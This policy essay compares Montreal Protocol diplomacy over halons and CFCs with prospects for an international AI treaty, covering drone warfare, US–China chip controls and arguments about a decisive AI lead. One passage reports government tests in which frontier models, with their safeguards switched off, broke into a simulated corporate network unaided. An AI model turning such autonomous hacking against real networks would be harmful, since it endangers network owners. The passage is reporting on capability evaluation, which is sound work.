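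Airlines are in a worse position than armies. Airliners still use halon 1301 to protect their engines and cargo holds, their fleets are growing, and they have no reserve comparable to the Pentagon's. In Maranion, Pizano and Woodcock's *2026 Progress Report*, a presentation to the parties in July 2026, the panel warned that aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least another 50 years. The International Civil Aviation Organization has encouraged governments to consider seeking an essential-use exemption for cargo holds. Exemptions were refused in 1993 and 1994 because existing stocks were sufficient, and the panel thinks that reason still holds in the near term.

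Some owners have been destroying halon in exchange for carbon credits, which pay for keeping a greenhouse gas out of the air. The EPA has demanded information about these projects, citing the needs of aviation, defence and energy, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks*. Because the treaty left old stock as the only supply, the EPA is now trying to preserve an ozone-depleting chemical.

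### Why the arrangement worked

Military demand for chemicals without substitutes was small. The armed forces and their suppliers had used a great deal of CFC-113, but substitutes replaced it in most uses within a few years. The remaining demand was mainly for halon in aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, and this halon could be recovered from old civilian systems as their owners replaced them.

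Military demand for halon was also finite, and an engineer could estimate it by counting the vehicles, multiplying by the halon in each and allowing for leaks. The Army badly misjudged when vehicles would be retired, but it could correct for that by converting some compartments or finding more halon. Demand also tended to fall, because new equipment such as the Stryker did not use halon in the crew compartment and the forces could save a lot of halon by changing how they tested and trained.

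Other countries had little reason to object to military halon reserves. An American reserve kept American tank crews safer without making their tanks more dangerous in a way that worried rival governments, and the ozone layer could withstand the modest leaks. The parties could therefore leave military stocks uncounted, and a state that kept its military supply gave up almost nothing by joining the treaty. A defence exemption for AI, by contrast, might leave unrestricted the uses that rivals most want to limit.

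## What military and strategic value AI has

Rival governments would object to a defence exemption for AI only if they thought military AI was worth having. Premise 3 holds that AI has great military and strategic value, or that governments believe it has. The evidence is uneven. Armed forces already use AI in war, and in tests the newest models break into computer networks that an earlier model could not. It is less clear how much of AI's economic benefit will turn into national power. The largest claim, that the first state with far superior AI would gain a lasting and decisive lead, rests almost entirely on argument.

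### Drones, targeting and planning

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence of AI's use in combat. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine makes and uses between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day, and that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. In 2025 Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes, a third of them on soldiers and the rest on weapons, vehicles and buildings. AI software searches satellite images and video from drones, hacked security cameras and mobile phones, and identifies targets almost as soon as they appear. AI running on cheap onboard chips also makes a drone less dependent on its radio link, which the enemy can jam.

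These figures measure the effect of drones, and AI accounts for only part of that effect. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that people still steered most drones in Ukraine by remote control. Ferguson calls the drones "increasingly AI-controlled" but was writing eight months later, so both may be right. The strike counts come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to publish high numbers.

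Scharre expects a bigger change once drones can coordinate. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Ten thousand drones that shared information could attack from many directions at once and adjust together as the enemy moved. Scharre thinks this will probably take several decades. Ferguson expects it much sooner, and argues that only AI could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. The timing matters for a treaty because governments may find it easier to limit a capability that nobody has yet.

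The American war with Iran, which began in February 2026, is weaker evidence because it requires guessing how the war would have gone with AI that the United States did not have. Ferguson thinks the Americans lost a war they should have won, and that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have found Iran's mobile missile launchers and protected shipping in the Gulf. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports part of his diagnosis. It criticises low stocks of munitions, slow buying of new technology and slow learning from modern battlefields, but it does not single out AI.

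Since the 1980s, air-defence systems have been able to shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once a person switches them to that mode, because people react too slowly. These systems have also made mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries fired on their own side in a couple of incidents.

Armed forces also use AI away from the front. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, mentions that several of the headquarters that run American operations use AI planning software made by his own company, Onebrief. Their adoption of the software establishes a military use, but it does not show whether the software gives an advantage, which depends on whether commanders make better or faster decisions with it.

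### Breaking into networks

Tests of hacking ability come closer to demonstrating a military advantage. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company network, the hardest this British government body had built. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network did so only in April.

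The conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A government working with the developer could have the safeguards removed, so their absence matters less for military value than for misuse by the public. For military use, the lack of a security team is more important, because a rival state would be watching its most important networks.

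Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. It was less clear how much the model improved on earlier models in practice at finding flaws, because those models were already good at this and companies were spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

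Better hacking models can help defenders as well as attackers. Defenders who find a flaw in their own software can usually repair it, and there may be fewer flaws to find as AI writes more of the world's code. Scharre has heard good analysts argue both that AI will favour attackers and that it will favour defenders. He points out that attackers need only one way in, that owners often fail to install repairs they already have, and that defenders may be more reluctant than attackers to release an unpredictable system on a network.

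Still, a state whose models succeed where its rival's fail has the kind of advantage that, according to premise 1, halon did not provide. It may be able to read the rival's secrets or disable the rival's equipment while keeping its own safe. Russia has already used cyberattacks to take down parts of Ukraine's power grid. The British test does not measure how large such a lead is between countries, because all three models came from one American company.

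### Wealth, science and power

AI could strengthen a country even if its armed forces never used it, as railways strengthened the United States in the nineteenth century. Scharre compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when countries rose or fell according to how fast they industrialised. Coal and steel output became measures of national power, and oil became worth fighting over. Scharre thinks computing power may now play a similar role, and that the United States has a massive advantage in it, partly because of the chipmaker Nvidia. He doubts that either the United States or China has a clear lead in data.

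The potential gain is large because much valuable work, including a good deal of research and engineering, is done on computers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. A country that could run millions of capable digital workers might grow richer and design weapons faster. But AI could be able to do these tasks in principle without yet doing them in working firms or laboratories.

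Wealth also converts only partly into military power. The Senate committee puts its proposed defence budget for 2027 at 3.22 per cent of American economic output. At that rate, each extra dollar the economy produced would yield about three cents for defence. A government can raise the share in an emergency, but it needs factories that can make what it wants to buy. Ferguson expects military power to depend on drone manufacturing, access to battlefield data and the ability to reform armed forces, as well as on AI. By his account, China dominates drone manufacturing but lacks good military training data because it has fought no war since 1979, while the United States has the leading AI industry but no competitive drone industry.

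The country with the best models may not get the largest economic benefit. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, notes that investors increasingly question the high spending on AI infrastructure. A fall in the market could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, and smaller countries could then compete by using AI well.

### The argument for a decisive lead

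The claim that one state could win an AI race outright usually concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but most describe a system that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as a person, with some independence. The American research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the collection by Kreps and colleagues on how a race to build AGI would affect international security. The editors note that several contributors describe a competition for an AGI-enabled weapon that remains undefined.

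For the lead to be decisive and lasting, four things would have to happen:

- One state obtains AI far better than any rival's.
- Its armed forces and industry turn that AI into usable power while it is still ahead.
- Its rivals cannot copy the AI or catch up by their own efforts.
- The resulting power overcomes whatever its rivals already have to deter an attack, including nuclear weapons.

If each of the four steps had an even chance and they were independent, all four would happen one time in sixteen. They are not independent, since a large enough gap in ability would make the other steps easier. So the argument depends heavily on how large the gap could become.

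The gaps so far have been modest. Scharre, speaking in late 2025, supposed that leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. People who expect a much larger gap usually think AI will do most of the work of improving AI, so that a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Ferguson reports that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, warned in June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. Even then, one country might not gain a runaway lead, because a rival a few months behind would soon have self-improving systems too, though it would need enough chips to run them.

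Scharre thinks the US armed forces are at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. If so, a one-year lead in the laboratory "means nothing" on the battlefield. The side that reorganises faster could be stronger even if its AI is slightly worse. Scharre says that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a new weapon, such as the tank, mattered more than having the first or best one.

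Spending supports Scharre's view, or did until recently. A couple of years before the interview, Bloomberg journalists estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," Scharre said. He was using "arms race" in the academic sense, where two rivals drive each other to spend more on defence than they normally would. He had already argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI does not meet that test. On the 2027 request of about $1.07 trillion, 1 per cent would be roughly $11 billion.

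The share may have risen since. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the whole national security establishment to adopt AI faster. But Lackey points out that an emergency budget request for $87.6 billion later that month had no dedicated money for the software this would require. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those. Lackey acknowledges that his company would profit from more spending, but his description fits the Senate committee's complaints about slow procurement.

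In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly that AI will be adopted slowly. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon it has its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, a state with much better AI would still have to change its procurement rules, training and chains of command before it got most of the military benefit.

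This objection is a good one for tanks, ships and aircraft, but it is weaker for hacking, where AI needs no new factories or vehicles. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view that cyber warfare will probably adopt AI fastest for this reason. War can also speed up adoption. Ukrainian firms work directly with combat units and release new versions of their drones within weeks.

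Rivals can soon imitate AI advances because algorithms are hard to keep secret. Researchers publish their work, and in Scharre's view the leading companies still share enough for ideas to spread quickly. Many developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that such models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and later evaluations found smaller gaps in cyber ability. A lead that short would be hard to make permanent. AI differs in this respect from stealth aircraft, which require know-how that is hard to copy.

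But copying may not continue as it has so far. The institute warns that its findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scharre accepts that laboratories might start guarding their methods as drug companies do. Even a perfect copy of a model would not make two countries equal if one had ten times as many chips to run it on.

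A country that leads in AI could also try to stop its rivals from catching up, by sabotage or by force. This would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but it requires a government willing to attack before its lead disappears. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that time to prevent a Soviet bomb.

**Nuclear deterrence.** James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or shoot down whatever survived. Fearon thinks AGI could not make either method reliable. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker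 also could not test its plan realistically beforehand, so it would risk its own cities on an untried attack.

Nuclear deterrence seems to me the most serious objection to the idea that AI could give a country a decisive lead, but AI could still provide substantial smaller advantages. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and deterrence has not stopped spying, cyberattacks or economic pressure among those that do. Fearon's argument also assumes that the opponent has arranged its forces to survive a first strike.

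### Why expectations matter

Governments must decide about AI before anyone knows how valuable it is. If negotiators expect a decisive lead, they may refuse a limit even if Fearon is right that no such lead is possible. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, stresses this gap between perception and reality. A state might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared the rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if the technology could never make that possible.

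Mistaken expectations about AI are hard to correct. Engineers could time how quickly halon put out a fire in a tank, and any army could repeat the tests to check the result. Governments can count each other's aircraft and ships, but Scharre notes that, short of fighting, they have no good way to compare their algorithms for controlling swarms. He also worries that people overestimate AI, as some drivers fatally did with Tesla's Autopilot, and that a government might go to war because it believed its AI would win.

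The US government is already reorganising its forces around what it expects from autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped to defeat a larger French army, though Vincent notes that he did not mention France's eventual victory in the war.

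The plan is better evidence than the old 1 per cent figure that officials believe AI has military value, because a new command requires Congress to change the law and the armed services to give up some control. It does not show that officials expect a decisive lead. The memo's stated aims are more modest, such as building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. Ukraine has done this at sea, using drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

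Private companies pay for most frontier models, so a state can expect a great deal from AI while its defence ministry spends little on it. Low military spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that governments do not value it. A state that expects a great deal from AI but spends little on it might still resist a treaty that slowed those companies down.

### AI compared with halon

Halon gave armies a useful form of protection without much of an advantage over each other. Three tests bring out how far AI differs.

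The quantity and quality of AI both matter militarily in a way that they did not for halon. A larger stock of halon kept more tanks supplied for longer, but did not make any of them safer. More computing power lets a country train better models and run more copies of them, and each copy can look for a way into a different network. A larger coordinated swarm might also beat a smaller one. However, an armed force that uses AI badly may gain little from having more.

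An ozone-style treaty is harder to reach for AI partly because a rival's AI could be a threat, whereas American fire extinguishers did not endanger Soviet crews. A rival's hacking models could endanger power grids and military networks, and its AI-guided weapons could force other armies to hand more decisions to machines. Bob Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense whom Scharre quotes, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Some military uses, such as repairing software or watching for troops gathering near a border, are less threatening and might make surprise attacks harder. But a model that is good at repairing software flaws will often be good at exploiting them too.

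Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for AI than they were for halon. Halon in an army tank was the same gas as halon in a computer room, but the Pentagon could keep its supply in separate cylinders and accounts. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, say that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work in exactly the same way, so checking one would expose the secrets of the other. Chatham House sees the commercial and military sectors becoming more closely tied as governments seek partnerships with their own technology firms. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, for example, and the British testers switched off its safeguards and turned it into a tool for breaking into networks.

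## Why the United States led the ozone negotiations

Premise 2 is that the leading state, the United States, wanted an ozone treaty. It did by the time the treaty was signed in September 1987. But that June, only two of the eleven agencies whose views went to President Reagan supported the treaty's deepest cut in its strongest form, and he had to overrule the rest. Whatever the American position on AI is now, American support for the ozone treaty was far from certain three months before the signing.

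The leading state on an issue is the one with the most power over it, and on ozone that power came from markets. The United States and the European Community together accounted for about three-quarters of world production and consumption, according to the State Department guidance that Benedick drafted in May 1987. Without the United States in the treaty, exporters would still have had a rich market that its rules didn't cover.

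### What American leadership consisted of

The United States proposed the treaty's basic structure. In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek an early freeze on emissions, followed by scheduled cuts, with regular reviews that could change the schedule or the list of chemicals (attachment to Benedick, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1987). In Geneva that December, the American delegation said the cuts might reach 95 per cent (UNEP, *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1987). The final treaty kept this structure but required smaller cuts.

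As leader, the United States also blocked treaty designs that would have hurt it. Canada wanted to base each country's emission limit 75 per cent on its economic output and 25 per cent on its population. The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) describes it as progress that negotiators had "deflected" proposals of this kind.

American diplomats also lobbied hard. Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official, drafted instructions for embassies to make the American case well before the talks began, as ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains* recounts. West Germany and Japan told American officials that such approaches had led them to rethink their positions. After the treaty was adopted, the State Department told all its diplomatic posts to urge their host governments to join by the end of 1988.

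The third tool was trade. Robert Reinstein, an American trade negotiator, describes the bargaining in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. He wanted to restrict trade with outsiders in the chemicals themselves, in products containing them, and in products made with them, such as electronics. The parties agreed to ban trade in the chemicals, list the products containing them later, and study whether restricting products made with them was feasible. Reinstein had countries like South Korea in mind. A Korean company that kept using CFCs could have undercut American refrigerator makers, whose costs would rise as they switched to substitutes. He says everybody eventually joined and nobody had to impose the restrictions.

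### The fight inside the Reagan administration

Opposition in Washington to an ozone treaty grew as agreement came closer. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led it, with allies in the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House budget and science offices, and the president's staff, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which collects declassified documents. In early 1987 they questioned the science and the cost to American companies.

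The Interior Department also argued that Europe and Japan should first match the 1978 American ban on most CFC spray cans. In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, Negroponte (1987) reminded Secretary of State George Shultz that other countries had already rejected this. Even with the ban, Americans used more CFCs per person than Europeans did.

Hodel's department and the science office made further demands, including compulsory verification and membership by most or all potential producers. Benedick thought these desirable, but he believed the two agencies were raising them to prevent a treaty, and he advised against making them conditions for joining. An official who demands strict verification may therefore be trying to prevent an agreement.

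On 1 June Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the Domestic Policy Council. He warned that a reversal would damage American credibility, because he, other senior officials and American ambassadors had urged foreign governments to adopt the American position. He proposed keeping the existing instructions and taking the matter to Reagan if other agencies had compelling objections. Meese replied the next day that all interested cabinet members should be heard. The president's Council of Economic Advisers, at first sceptical, had by then estimated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would be about 100 times the costs.

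All the agencies supported a freeze, and most accepted an automatic 20 per cent cut. They split over a further cut of 30 per cent, about eight years after the treaty took effect. The Domestic Policy Council set out the positions for Reagan in its options paper:

| Further 30 per cent cut | Agencies in favour |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it | State Department, EPA |
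| Only if a majority of the parties voted for it | Defense, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality |
| Not scheduled for now | Interior, Commerce, White House science office |

The choice between the first two options determined which side would have to win a vote. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, wanted a firm schedule because it would give companies a reason to develop substitutes. Shultz had told Meese that American industry could probably make the 20 per cent cut with existing products and processes but would need new ones for the further 30 per cent.

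Benedick reported on 9 June that the Trade Representative, the Justice Department and possibly the Defense Department were leaning towards the State Department's position. All three ended up preferring a vote.

Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled the automatic cut. He also sided with the State Department and the EPA on every other disputed question in the paper. The White House issued these decisions as formal instructions on 25 June but did not publicise them (White House, 1987).

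Nobody has fully explained Reagan's decision. Benedick credited Shultz's personal intervention. The National Security Archive also points to the economists' estimate, and notes that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened conservatives in the administration. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) also mentions the 1988 election, though Reagan could not run again.

The United States grew cautious again in September. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported that the American delegation in Montreal had proposed a tougher condition for the treaty to take effect, which would have let any country making at least 10 per cent of the world's CFCs hold it up by refusing to ratify. American officials said they wanted to protect their industry from competitors outside the treaty. The Soviet Union supported the idea, while Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several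 Scandinavian countries opposed it. The final treaty required ratification by at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

### The threat of acting alone

The best argument for a treaty was that the United States might have to cut CFCs anyway. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to propose rules for any substance it could reasonably expect to affect the ozone layer and endanger public health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to propose a decision in 1987. In early June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling on negotiators to seek a prompt, automatic cut of at least half. Bills in both houses would have made the United States cut CFCs by up to 95 per cent on its own.

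American companies faced cuts with or without a treaty, so the administration could not simply compare the cost of a treaty with the cost of doing nothing. Only a treaty would impose cuts on foreign competitors too. Shultz called unilateral controls the worst possible outcome for industry and consumers. His State Department had an interest in stressing this danger, but the Domestic Policy Council's options paper contained the same warning, even though many of the council's members opposed the department.

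American industry also softened its position in September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 producers and users, dropped its total opposition to controls and accepted that governments might limit future growth in CFCs. In May 1987 industry still officially opposed any reduction, although companies had said informally that they could accept 20 per cent. Militello's argument that strong business support defeated the treaty's opponents is therefore too simple.

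The same pressure could arise over AI. A government that expected strict rules from its own legislature or courts would have good reason to seek a treaty that bound foreign companies as well. But legislators may be less willing to restrict something they consider vital to national defence.

### A treaty between military rivals

The Cold War intruded on the negotiations. At the first session, in December 1986, the Soviet delegation objected to a West German expert because he worked for an environmental agency in West Berlin, which the Soviet Union said was there illegally. France replied on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. The exchange of letters went into an annex to the meeting's report, and the talks continued. A Soviet professor, Vladimir Zakharov, chaired the scientific group that considered which chemicals to include.

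Accounts differ on how firmly the Soviet Union resisted deep cuts. The National Security Archive lists it with the European Community and Japan as a staunch opponent of the further 30 per cent cut. After the April session, Negroponte reported in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (1987) that all three had indicated the draft might be too strong. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the Soviet representative had urged the meeting to begin with something most countries could accept, even at modest levels.

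But in his guidance of May 1987, Benedick described a more flexible Soviet position. He wrote that the Soviet delegation had not opposed the 20 per cent cut and was leaning towards making the further 30 per cent cut automatic. If he was right, the Soviet delegation was closer to the State Department on this point than the Pentagon was.

The Soviet Union wanted room for the industrial expansion it had already planned, as Butcher recalled. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a clause that fits this request. It let a country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline if the country had started or contracted for them before 16 September 1987 and provided for them in national legislation before 1987. The country had to complete them by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per person. The clause names no country, but it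 suited an economy run by state plans.

The other parties also made a concession to the Soviet Union on ratification. The Soviet Union wanted at least 11 countries to ratify the treaty before it took effect, instead of the nine in an early draft. American negotiators had permission to accept this, and the final number was 11. The Soviet Union failed to get 1986 removed as the reference year, but it joined in November 1988, before the treaty took effect.

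Halons were the most sensitive chemicals for both the American and Soviet armed forces. In December 1986 the Soviet delegation argued that halons were not CFCs and so fell outside the group's mandate. About half of the experts read the mandate the same way, but Reinstein remembers that the Soviets were also very concerned about keeping halons for military aircraft. The Pentagon, too, wanted to protect its supply. The freeze on halons did not start until 1992.

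American negotiating instructions in June covered only two halons, 1211 and 1301. The final treaty added halon 2402, which mattered more to the Soviets, but it imposed a freeze on halons, so both sides still had a supply.

Military rivalry alone therefore did not prevent a treaty, most likely because CFCs had little effect on the rivalry. If the Soviet Union had secretly made more refrigerant, it would have harmed the ozone layer and perhaps taken some sales, but it would not have been better able to attack the United States. Improving relations may also have helped, since the two governments signed a treaty to scrap a class of nuclear missiles in December 1987. However, the ozone treaty was weakest on halons, the chemicals with the clearest use in combat, which suggests that military value did matter.

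Hostility between the United States and China therefore does not by itself rule out an ozone-style treaty for AI. The objection must depend on the claim that AI would change what each country could do to the other.

### How much the leading state mattered

American officials have given their own country much of the credit for the ozone treaty. In *Climate Change Negotiations*, Smith (2010), who later led the American ozone delegation, considers American leadership from the beginning one of the critical factors. But an earlier attempt to agree on limits had failed despite American support.

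Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group in 1983 to seek controls on CFCs, and the United States joined late that year. Militello writes that the European Community, the Soviet Union and Japan rejected the group's proposal in early 1985. The Vienna Convention, adopted that March, set no limits on CFCs.

Over the next two years, scientists reported the ozone hole, American industry softened its opposition, and Congress and the courts made unilateral rules more likely. The United States also stopped pressing for a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans. It had already banned most of them at home, so other countries would have borne most of the cost. American power may have been necessary for the treaty, but the United States also needed a proposal that other producers could accept.

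In April 1987 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, brought leading ozone modellers to Würzburg, West Germany, to run their models on the same nine scenarios. Their results were similar, so governments could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to wait. At the Geneva session later that month, Tolba called for a freeze in 1990 and a 20 per cent cut every two years after that, reaching zero by 2000. His proposal was more ambitious than the treaty governments signed.

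Tolba then gathered a small group of delegation heads, including the American and Soviet ones, and wrote the draft containing the cuts of 20 and 30 per cent. In private, Negroponte credited Tolba's "effective leadership" with bringing agreement within reach. This is good evidence of Tolba's importance, because the State Department was usually keen to claim the credit itself.

The Nordic countries kept pressing for stronger limits, and Sweden helped to break a deadlock between the United States and the European Community. The Community wanted to limit only production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption. Reinstein says the Community exported about 40 per cent of its output, so its companies could have met a production limit by exporting less, leaving countries that depended on imports with shortages.

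Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission agreed over dinner that the only solution was to limit both. Their instructions barred them from proposing this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The EPA then objected, and Reinstein had to overcome its resistance in the last week of negotiations. In his account, the hardest bargaining was between allies competing for chemical markets, while the Soviet delegation was fairly quiet.

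DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it revived the research and supported international limits on the growth of CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that this shift greatly helped make the treaty possible, and that companies' choices of technology largely determined how fast governments could tighten it afterwards.

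Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects single-cause explanations, such as one company's search for profits or agreement among scientists. The failure in 1985 supports him, and it is equally strong evidence against crediting the leading state alone. The United States contributed a workable structure and a market that other countries needed to keep. Without the United States, the Nordic countries and Tolba would probably have struggled to change the European Community's position.

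The United States did not keep leading in the same way. DuPont and other companies invested heavily in HCFCs, which still damage ozone, while the British company ICI moved more decisively to HFCs, which do not. By the early 1990s most European governments were pressing for an early end to HCFCs, but the United States was more reluctant. The treaty kept getting stronger anyway. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* similarly expects any American reversal on the treaty's present HFC limits to be "significant but not fatal".

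## American and Chinese aims for AI, and what the two have agreed

The United States designed much of the 1987 ozone treaty and pressed other governments to accept it. On AI it has mostly resisted international limits, while China, which is behind, has called for keeping the technology "under human control". Both governments say they intend to lead. Since 2024 they have nevertheless agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the American Treasury Secretary, a rule about military decisions. None of these agreements limits the AI that either country can build.

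### What the United States says it wants

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance. It argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The part on diplomacy is mainly about countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies, closing gaps in the controls on chip exports, and selling allies complete American packages of chips, models and software so that they do not come to depend on China's. The plan also has American agencies test frontier models for the help they could give with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it proposes no treaty.

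The Defense Department's AI strategy, from January 2026, is blunter, telling the armed forces to become "AI-first". It aims to have the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. It also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The department has therefore put speed ahead of safety on paper, but its slow procurement suggests that practice is some way behind.

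Senior American officials describe AI as a contest with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with Beijing, said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

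Remarks like these cost nothing to make. Chip policy is better evidence of what the government believes, because it costs American companies sales.

### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Nvidia then designed weaker chips that were within the limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover those too.

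Trump's second administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying weaker chips would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

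The United States would hardly sell China its second-best chips for a 25 per cent cut if it were convinced that chips would settle a contest for survival. Lutnick's argument suggests another reading, that the sales were a way of staying ahead. If so, they have had little success. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as seeing "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds its own chips. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. The same report says that Bessent played down differences he had previously voiced between his department and Lutnick's over chip restrictions.

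The latest rule tightened the controls again when it took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by Morrison Foerster, an American law firm. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If they are right, the United States can slow Chinese AI more by acting alone than any agreement so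 far has slowed either side.

### What China says it wants

In 2017, before the current AI race began, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The current five-year plan, which also runs to 2030, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the source of this translation, describes AI as a central part of the plan. A separate programme called "AI Plus", which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims to put AI to use across the economy and sets targets for how widely people and firms should adopt it. So the Chinese documents give at least as much weight to using AI as to having the best model.

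China's international proposals sound quite different. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, treats AI as a public good that countries should share. It gives the United Nations a leading role and promises to help poorer countries with computing power, data and training. It also calls for common safety testing and sharing information about threats. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the same time. A year later, at its annual conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

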